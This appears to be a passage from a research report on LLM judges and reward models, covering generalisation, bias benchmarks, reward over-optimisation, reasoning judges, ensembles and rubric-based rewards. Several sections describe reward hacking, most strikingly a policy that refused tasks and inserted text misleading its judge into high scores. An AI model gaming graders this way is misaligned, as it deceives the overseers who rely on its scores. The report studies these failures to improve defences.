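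Judges transferred more easily from stronger models to weaker ones. On the weaker models' answers, they scored between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. So a developer who can afford only one set of labels should probably label the newest outputs. For two of the three base models, updating an old judge with newer answers closed nearly all of its gap with a new judge trained from scratch.

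New questions were as much of a problem as new models. In 17 of 18 cases, judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on fresh answers to questions from their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, usually lost the most. In mathematics, a judge can learn the answer to a training question and recognise it later. It can't do quite the same with a story prompt, so this loss may be smaller in soft domains. The loss on newer outputs could easily be larger there, because a right answer in mathematics stays right whoever writes it, while the labels in LitBench come from readers who had seen very little good prose by a machine.

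### Weak labels and hard cases

Older research asked a more optimistic question, which was whether a strong model could learn more from poor labels than the labels contained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at OpenAI trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those. They measured success as the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

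(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model after training on true labels. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about a tenth. For example, if the teacher scored 60% and the ceiling was 70%, the student would reach about 61%. Students on that task also tended to get worse partway through training when the teacher was much smaller, because they began to copy its mistakes.

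This matters to anyone with few human labels who plans to train a small grader on them and let it label the rest. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this plan with newer open models and six public preference datasets. They trained a small reward model on half of each dataset's labels, then used it to relabel the other half for training a model with 8 billion parameters. On new pairs from the same dataset, the larger model finished on average only 1.0 point below its ceiling, a far more encouraging result than the one from 2023. On other datasets that were also about helpfulness, or also about harmlessness, it finished 6.4 points below.

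The weak labels caused only 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The other 5.2 would have remained with the datasets' original labels, so most of the drop came from moving between datasets that supposedly measured the same thing. Le and colleagues reduced the total to 5.5 points by penalising the larger model when its internal representations of the answers drifted from those it had learned in pretraining. They attribute the improvement to preserving general knowledge that training on one dataset tends to overwrite. The datasets differ in their prompts, writing styles and annotators' instructions, so these results don't show which difference causes the drop.

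Sun and colleagues (2024) studied the related question of whether training on easy tasks prepares a model for hard ones. Singh and colleagues connect this to the problem of overseeing AI systems when people can reliably supervise only the easy cases. In soft domains, the easy cases are pairs with an obvious winner, and benchmarks tend to use those pairs. Scientific Judge was trained on harder pairs, with leads as small as eight citations, but its main test required a lead of at least 32 citations that was also at least half the winner's total. The judge's accuracy on close calls between good papers may be much lower than 82.7%.

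### Readers who want different things

A grader may also be used for a reader whose wishes differ from those of the people who labelled its training data. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying how formal, concise, technical, objective and organised they were. The models then wrote four new versions of each prompt, each of which made a different answer the right one. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal answer matched a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one matched a request for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop.

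The best of 24 graders, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2, chose the better of two answers 70.0% of the time. The highest score for choosing the best of four answers was 49.3%, against 25% for guessing. This lower score is about what one should expect, though Zhou and Li treat it as a separate weakness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a grader that is right on 70% of pairs would find the best of four about 44% of the time.

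Rewording the request changed many of the rankings. Skywork ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings in 58% of cases. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, which ranked all four answers at once and was almost as accurate on pairs, kept the same order in only 16%. This measure is strict, because swapping the two worst answers counts as a change, but such changes would add noise to the reward of a policy in training.

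These requests state what the reader wants, so *RMGAP* largely tests whether a grader takes instructions into account. Language models wrote all the requests and answers. Judging on behalf of a magazine editor who has never put a preference into words is a different problem, because the grader has only the editor's past choices to work from.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn one person's taste from 15 choices. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of research proposals for the system to learn from and another 10 pairs to test it. GPT-5.5 first rates every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The system then predicts a choice between proposals A and B from the sign of

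U = w · (s(A) − s(B)) + Σ α_r (a_r(A) − a_r(B))

Here s holds a proposal's six ratings, and w holds the weight of each criterion. Each a_r measures how far a special rule applies to a proposal, and α_r is that rule's weight. These rules cover preferences that depend on context, such as caring about novelty only when a method is simple. The system starts from weights and rules that reproduce the choices of a panel of language models. It then adjusts the weights to fit the researcher's 15 choices, and adds a personal rule only if it improves predictions of choices left out of the fitting.

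The system scored 0.693 on a measure that counts a prediction as correct only if it is right in both orders, and gives more weight to predictions where the researcher was confident. GPT-5.5 scored 0.479 with the 15 choices in its prompt. But the starting weights and rules, which used no information about the individual, scored 0.680. If all 70 comparisons counted equally, learning about each person would have added about one correct prediction.

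That is very thin evidence for a method said to capture "sharply different tastes". Some other results are more encouraging. When two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, the full system recovered more of these conflicts than adjusting the weights alone did. With a smaller GPT model, the score rose from 0.538 with no personal choices to 0.613 with 15, though not steadily. Twenty scientists also used the system to explore proposals, and its suggestions drew more interest than GPT-5.5's in 68% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But GPT-5.5 with the history in its prompt was a weaker competitor than the impersonal starting point, which the scientists didn't compare against.

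When the system started from Scientific Judge instead, it scored 0.644 after seeing the same 15 choices. This could be due to chance, given so few comparisons, but it doesn't suggest that starting with a judge of what a whole field cites helps predict what one member of that field would choose to work on.

### Changing a text without changing its merit

When a grader fails on a new dataset, it is hard to know which difference caused the failure. Altering a text deliberately gives a clearer answer. For the benchmark JudgeBiasBench, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started with pairs of answers that people had compared and introduced 12 kinds of irrelevant change:

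- **Style:** A language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one was longer, better formatted, more assertive, more flattering to the user, more cheerful or fuller of specific detail, or cited an authority.
- **Context:** The answers stayed the same, but a note claimed that most people preferred the worse one, or the words "wait, let me think about it" came just before it.
- **Order:** The worse answer moved from second place to first.
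- **Identity:** The better answer began by mentioning its writer's gender or race.

A second language model checked that the better answer was still better in pairs where answers had been rewritten or had an identity added. The researchers then calculated what percentage of each grader's correct verdicts became wrong after the change. The table gives this percentage for some of the 18 graders, beside their accuracy on the original pairs. Reward models have no figure for position because they score each answer separately.

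| Grader | Accuracy on original pairs | All biases | Length | Formatting | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4% | 11.8% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 52.8% |
| Prometheus-7B, trained as a judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 51.2% | 53.2% | 30.8% |
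| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 15.5% | 20.4% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 38.2% | 35.2% | – |

The last two rows are the most useful for this report's question. They show two reward models of the same size and almost identical accuracy, but an irrelevant change misleads the first half as often as the second, which makes the first clearly the better choice for training a policy. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the Skywork models' larger and better-curated preference data. They also report that training graders on pairs with planted biases made them more robust with little loss of general accuracy.

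Much of the 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best graders, looks like inconsistency. After the changes, it got 384 pairs wrong that it had previously got right, but also got 291 right that it had previously got wrong. The net loss was 93 pairs out of 4,504, or about two points of accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained only 118, a difference too large to be noise.

Some of the changes may also be relevant to an answer's quality. An answer to an arithmetic question that opens with "I am a woman" is a bit odd, and a judge might reasonably mark it down for that, without prejudice. Several reward models reversed more than a third of their correct verdicts on the gender and race tests, which could reflect prejudice or a dislike of odd openings. The researchers could have separated the two by comparing the effects of different identities, or by testing an equally pointless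 sentence about the weather.

### A taste for predictable prose

Judges also tend to favour their own writing and that of related models. In 2024 Wataoka and colleagues traced this to predictability. Judges gave higher scores than people did to text that they could easily predict, whoever had written it. This suggests that if training makes a model's prose more predictable, and also makes the model favour predictable prose as a judge, then the judge would not reward a policy for learning to write more originally.

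Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Every copy wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. They measured each story's predictability by its average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gave to the token that came next.

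Training made the writing more predictable. OLMo-2's stories were 7% to 9% less surprising after training, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising, as measured with a base model from the other family.

Training hardly changed the models as judges. Each copy compared 200 pairs of stories by the other model family, and the researchers estimated how much a story's predictability affected its chance of winning, with length held constant. When the judges were asked which story was better, training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable story by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the estimates are rough, and a shift of up to about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. Because no judge read its own family's stories, the experiment doesn't test self-preference directly.

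Asking which story was "more creative" exposed a much worse problem. As a basic check, the judges compared intact stories with the same words in random order. The table gives the share of pairs in which they chose the intact story:

| Judge | "Better" | "More creative" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before training | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, after all training | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, before training | 97% | 88% |
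| Zephyr, after learning to imitate example answers | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, after all training | 98% | 40% |

OLMo-2's trained judges mostly gave the same letter whichever order the stories came in. The middle version of Zephyr, by contrast, confidently chose the scrambled words. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it had come to treat "creative" as "unusual". On this question, both trained families also favoured longer stories and one position more than their base models did.

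No judge, trained or not, could reliably tell when a story answered a different prompt from the one it was given. The judges chose the story that fitted the prompt 50% to 70% of the time, even when asked which story was better. Developers would benefit from running checks like these before buying any labels, since shuffling words and swapping prompts costs nothing. But these models are small, and larger ones may well pass.

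Even a clear preference for predictable stories wouldn't have proved a bias, because surprise in Zephyr's stories was sometimes a sign of a mistake. The researchers tried to produce stories that were less predictable but just as good, and couldn't do so reliably. They had Zephyr write some stories at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent, and also picked out the more surprising of its ordinary stories. Reading eight pairs blind, they preferred the more predictable story in six of them. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, including one from the higher temperature that contradicted itself.

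### Where both kinds of test stop

Natural and artificial tests have nearly opposite weaknesses. A natural test, such as one on a later year or another metric, can use choices that people really made, but so much changes at once that a failure is hard to explain. A success can also mislead. Scientific Judge did well on citations, review scores and online attention, but if confident abstracts help a paper on all three, a judge that rewarded confidence would also have done well.

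Altering a text isolates one cause, but somebody has to think of the alteration first. The 12 changes in JudgeBiasBench mostly test for biases that researchers already knew about. The benchmark also relies on a language model to check that the better answer is still better after the change. If that model has the same weakness as the graders, the check will throw out the pairs that would have exposed it. Resisting all 12 changes also wouldn't bring a grader's taste any closer to a particular reader's.

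The two could easily be combined. Someone could take Scientific Judge's test pairs, rewrite the less cited paper's abstract in more confident language with the same claims, and count how many verdicts change. This would need no new labels because the real citations would still determine the right answers. A second version could add a sentence reporting an experiment that never took place. Scientific Thinker already writes sentences like that, and Tong and colleagues don't report how much such sentences raise an idea's chance of winning.

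## Training against a grader when a stronger model stands in for the truth

Researchers have to measure the true quality of a policy's outputs repeatedly to see whether the policy improves as it trains against a grader. Paying people for that many judgments would be very expensive, so most experiments use a stronger model instead.

### The original experiment

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. They chose a large grader, the gold judge, to stand in for people, so that whatever it scored higher counted as better. The experiment had four steps:

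1. The gold judge labelled pairs of answers.
2. Smaller models, the proxy graders, learned from those labels.
3. A policy learned to get high scores from one proxy grader.
4. The gold judge scored the policy's answers at intervals, but the policy never trained on these scores.

The gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers kept a tenth for testing. The proxy graders had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

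The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy's weights. Either way, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

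Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

R is the change in gold score since the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly it then turns downward.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the second formula. The slope of the curve is then 1 − 0.4 − 0.4·log d, which reaches zero when log d = 1.5. The gold score R therefore peaks at about 1.8 near d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20. It falls back to zero when log d = 2.5, near d = 12. By then the policy is no better than it was before training, although the proxy's score has risen throughout.

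Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less trustworthy near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

One riddle in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the policy had ten tries, the proxy scored "a sponge" highest, which is the usual answer. With 100 tries, it scored "a tornado" highest, though the gold judge scored that far lower than the sponge. With 30,000 tries, the proxy's top answer was "a pothole", and the gold judge also wrongly scored that slightly above the sponge.

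Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would only shrink the gains in gold score, so they can't explain why it falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the ones the proxy was trained on.

### What more labels and larger graders changed

Larger proxies withstood more optimization. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size of proxy, while b fell as the proxies grew. If b drops only from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example above, the peak moves from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3, and its height rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

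More labels also gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, though the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues suggests that such gains soon become small. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't. The proxies were small models from the GPT-3 generation, each learning to score from scratch, so this threshold may not apply to an LLM judge that already agrees with readers most of the time before training.

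A larger policy didn't exploit the proxy any faster. A policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its initial policy.

Since the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, a developer could collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Suppose the developer covers the same distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new proxy for each. By the formula, this adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. Four rounds would add about 2.5 at the peak of the first example, more than doubling the gain. But the calculation assumes every round's proxy is as good as the first, which might take four times as many labels, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

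### The same curve without a separate grader

Some methods skip the grader and train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. It treats the policy itself as a grader whose score for a text is

β · log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

Training then fits these scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, making preferred texts more probable relative to rejected ones. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

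Over-optimisation occurs even when there is no separate score to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4, as the gold judge, compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. With small values of β, the best results often came after a quarter of one pass through the data.

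Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, although a simple quadratic in d did about as well. The smallest model over-optimised most. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of a policy's implied scores was not clearly related to the quality of its summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to texts that nobody compared. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that writes A and B equally often fits the votes perfectly, but so does a policy that nearly always writes C, because no vote involves C. Real datasets leave many more answers uncompared.

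### Reasoning judges that seemed to work

A grader that reasons before it scores might be harder to exploit. Liu and colleagues tested this in the training loop described earlier, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters were trained to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges were trained to copy the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained further with reinforcement learning.

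Policies hacked the non-reasoning judges at every size. Most reached the highest possible score from the judge they trained on, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and raised the peak that came before it. Under reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, by contrast, the gold scores kept climbing. The table compares the judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, with the results of training:

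| Judge | Agreement on fixed texts | Policy's final gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned only by reinforcement | 86.0 | Low |

Static agreement with the gold judge barely predicted how well a judge worked for training here. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the smaller reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained on it scored far worse with the gold judge. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point but produced opposite training results.

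Judges that reasoned at greater length also did better. Those that copied short reasoning, averaging 43 tokens (words or parts of words), were hacked more than those that copied about 200 tokens, and neither did as well as the judges that wrote nearly 1,000. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better than its non-reasoning counterpart, but the policies trained against it still got worse as training went on.

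By the experiment's own definition of quality, the larger reasoning judges had solved the problem. But when Liu and colleagues read outputs from the most successful policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they found that it refused the task and added text that misled the judge into rating the refusal as correct. It did this in all 100 outputs they checked. The gold scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, presumably once the policies found a strategy that worked.

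The gold judge's instructions already warned about outputs written to win a high score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to target this trick, but the gold judge still gave high scores to outputs that used it.

The trick also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the Llama policy's outputs to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That placed the policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. A second strong judge therefore offers limited protection, even when it is a different model, uses a different prompt and compares answers in pairs.

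### Reasoning judges that did worse on fiction

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, ran a similar experiment on short stories and got nearly the opposite result. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from LitBench to predict which story had more votes. The model, which picks the better story without reasoning, was right on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs, and they used it as the gold judge.

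The gold judge then relabelled almost 22,000 other pairs, which were used to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Answer-only judges learned to name the gold judge's choice directly, while reasoning judges were trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching the same verdict. On fixed pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

The researchers then used each judge to train a policy with an online form of DPO. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the winner became the preferred text for that update. The gold judge later compared stories from different points in training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

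The table gives the lead of the policy trained by an answer-only judge over the one trained by a reasoning judge of the same size, each at its best point:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
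| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The reasoning judges did worse in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The intervals account for chance in the comparisons but not for differences between training runs. Each result comes from one run per judge, so a repeat could come out differently.

The policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run, the policy's rating from its own reasoning judge kept rising between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. With a gap that large, the gold judge would choose the earlier policy's story over the later one's about 85% of the time.

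Choosing the most accurate version of a judge can lead to a worse policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that was right on 79.2% of fixed pairs produced a better policy than the later one that was right on 82.3%. This result comes from a single comparison.

Training the judges still helped. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, the best gold rating was 961 when the judge had been trained on labels and 476 when it hadn't. Increasing the judge's size also helped, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Unlike in Gao's experiment, larger policies sometimes peaked sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

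The winning stories could be repetitive. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories by the answer-only judge's policy opened with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect how often a line recurs across the whole set. The line may be a good opening, and using it is no disadvantage when both stories do, but someone reading a collection of these stories would quickly get bored.

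Raychev and colleagues also had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings. It preferred the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to show a clear preference. Based on the gold ratings, that policy should have won about 60. Qwen3 had different instructions from the gold judge, and the researchers had picked each policy's best point by its gold rating, which tends to exaggerate leads. Even so, much of the advantage in the table may appear only when the gold judge does the rating.

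### Why the two experiments disagree

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained explain part of the conflict. Liu's successful judges learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning, while Raychev's were rewarded for correct verdicts and had no gold reasoning to copy. When Liu and colleagues trained judges by reinforcement alone, policies hacked those judges as well. So in both sets of experiments, reasoning judges trained this way gave a poor reward, possibly because rewarding the verdict leaves the reasoning unchecked. Reasoning that works on the training pairs may then fail on the new kinds of text that a policy writes.

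In both experiments, the winning proxy was the one whose training made it most like the gold judge, and that similarity could explain the results equally well. Liu's best proxies had copied the reasoning of a gold judge that reasoned, while Raychev's usually answered directly, as the gold judge did. A proxy that resembles the gold judge probably shares more of its mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores.

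Suppose a policy's stories get worse by one point but exploit a mistake that adds three points to both the proxy's score and the gold judge's score. The gold score goes up by two, and the researchers record an improvement. If only the proxy had made this mistake, the same stories would have lowered the gold score by one, and the researchers would have recorded reward hacking. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found an extreme version of the first case.

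Raychev and colleagues consider this possibility for their own results and can't rule it out, since all their judges come from the same model family. Repeating the fiction experiment with a gold judge that reasons would be a good test. If reasoning proxies then won, the original result would mostly reflect how closely the proxies resembled the gold judge.

Other differences could also matter. Liu and colleagues trained on general chatbot requests for up to 1,200 steps, while the main comparison on fiction covers about 460. Training on fiction may have stopped before the policies found a trick like the one that appeared after step 700. The paired comparisons used on fiction are probably not the cause, because Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of their experiment with judges that compared pairs.

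A falling gold score is much better evidence than a rising one. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the policy has found something that the proxy overrates and the gold judge doesn't. A rise in the gold score could be real improvement or a mistake that both judges make, so these experiments probably understate over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup also leaves out any difference between the gold judge's labels and what people want. For fiction that difference could be large, since the gold judge disagreed with a fifth of the readers' votes before any policy had trained against proxies that imitate it.

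### A check with a real answer key

Mathematics avoids the problem because an answer key can replace the gold judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on grade-school math problems. The reward came from a language model that read each solution and judged, without seeing the key, whether the final answer was correct.

None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than four points, and several lowered it badly. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of the smaller policy's answers to accepting 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge ended up accepting every answer, though only 2% were correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge was harder to exploit, and accuracy stayed level.

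Wang then used the answer key itself as the reward. The larger policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so its failure to improve with the judges may have had other causes.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent. One solution, which added up the pictures three children had drawn, was correct until the last step, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it. A gold judge with the same weakness would have accepted it too, and the experiment would have looked like a success. The judges in this test were fairly small and gave their verdicts without reasoning, so the exact numbers wouldn't carry over to stronger judges.

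### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

If graders fail on unfamiliar text, a KL penalty should help by keeping the policy from straying far. The evidence that it helps is mixed.

In Gao's experiment, the penalty slowed the policy down but did not improve its gold score at any given distance from the starting point. Its effect was much like stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and the policy hacked the judge every time. On fiction, Raychev and colleagues got better results with weaker penalties over the range they tried. Their policy's best gold rating was under 400 with a penalty strength (β) of 0.1 and above 1,100 with 0.002. The policies trained with stronger penalties had probably not yet reached the point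 where the penalty helps.

Other experiments found that a KL penalty helps. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found that a penalty of 0.2 eliminated over-optimisation but considerably lowered the gold score. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that training with a KL penalty worked decently, while training with no restraint usually gave only modest gains. Steering training away from solutions with large gradients worked better still, especially with weak reward models.

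These results are easier to reconcile if the penalty only controls how far the policy moves from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty limits the damage a faulty proxy can do without repairing the proxy. The policy still moves toward whatever the proxy overrates. A penalty of the right strength stops it near the point where the gold score peaks, while a stronger one stops it earlier and a weaker one lets it continue past the peak. A developer who has only the proxy's score can't tell where that peak is.

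### Using several graders at once

Another defence is to train several proxy graders and combine their scores, in the hope that if one overrates a text, the others won't. This takes more computing time but no extra labels, because all the graders can be trained on the same ones.

Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the five scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The gold judge was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

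The choice of rule matters when one grader goes wrong. Suppose the five graders give one story scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 11, and all give another story 6.5. The first story has the higher average, 7 to 6.5, but the second has the higher minimum, 6.5 to 6. The second also ranks higher if we subtract half the variance from the average, because the first story's variance is 4, which lowers its score to 5, while the second story's score stays at 6.5.

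In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation, while the plain average still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of just 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model had needed a penalty 20 times as strong. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar results with less computation by putting three scoring heads on one model instead of training three models.

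These are the most encouraging results for any defence, but the setup favours this defence. Each proxy's errors are measured against the gold judge, so any mistake they share counts as correct. The labels were also reversed at random, whereas real annotators make systematic mistakes, such as preferring longer answers, which all five graders would learn.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and better still when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

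A formula in Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, makes the limit precise. If J graders have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging this many independent graders would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between graders, five are equivalent to 1.7 independent graders and a hundred to 1.98, and adding more never brings the total above two.

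This matters more under optimisation, because a search picks the answers with the largest errors. Suppose a policy keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers and the graders' errors are roughly normal. According to Afrin and Shihab, a single grader may then overrate the chosen answer by up to 3.7 standard deviations on average. Using five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lowers that limit to 2.9, and using an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.6.

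Using models from different families should lower the correlation, but it may not be enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models from four families, with grade-school mathematics as the test. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average verdict kept rising. Taking the lowest verdict might have worked better, since averaging also failed for Coste and colleagues.

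Disagreement among the graders is a poor warning sign for the same reason. It reveals only the errors they don't share, which averaging already reduces. Suppose every grader scores flowery stories two points too high. Their scores would be the same if flowery stories were two points better, so you can't tell these cases apart by analyzing the scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general.

Adding a stronger model as a reference helps only if its errors are understood. Random noise in the reference looks like an error that all the graders share, so an audit based on one noisy reference will overstate the shared error. If the reference overrates flowery stories as the graders do, the audit will miss that error. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two references whose errors are unrelated, because noise that appears in only one then cancels out. The same trick worked on both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1,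 which suggests that two language models are unlikely to have unrelated errors.

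## Training against written rubrics

If five graders all overrate flowery stories, no one can detect the mistake from their scores alone. Developers hope to avoid this by replacing one large judgment with several small ones. Experts write down what a good answer needs, an LLM judge checks each criterion, and the results add up to a reward. The experts write the criteria once, and the judge can then score millions of answers. Anyone who doubts a score can look up which criteria produced it, whereas a reward model gives only a single number. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that splitting quality into criteria makes it possible to check work in fields without an answer key.

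### How criteria add up to a reward

Suppose a user asks what to tell a friend who wants to borrow $2,000. An expert might write these four criteria, the last of which describes a fault and so has a negative weight:

| Criterion | Weight | Result for one answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to lend the money | 4 | Met | 4 |
| Explains how a loan could strain the friendship | 3 | Not met | 0 |
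| Suggests words for the reply | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Assumes facts about the friend that the user didn't give | −1 | Fault absent | 1 |

The answer earns 7 of 10 possible points, so its reward is 0.7. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the general formula as

reward = (weights of good features present + sizes of the weights of faults absent) / (total size of all weights)

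Suppose the answer only says "since you two are friends", but the judge counts this as explaining the strain on the friendship, so the reward rises to 1.0. This is a judge error, because the judge marked a criterion as met when it wasn't.

Now suppose the answer is condescending and 2,000 words long. No criterion covers tone or length, so even a perfect judge would give it 0.7. This is a rubric gap, which has to be fixed by improving the rubric, since a better judge only reduces judge errors.

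A single judge error can strongly affect training. Suppose a policy writes eight answers, seven score 0.7, and the judge wrongly scores the eighth higher. Because the training algorithm divides by the spread of the scores, it favours the eighth answer as strongly at 0.71 as at 1.0.

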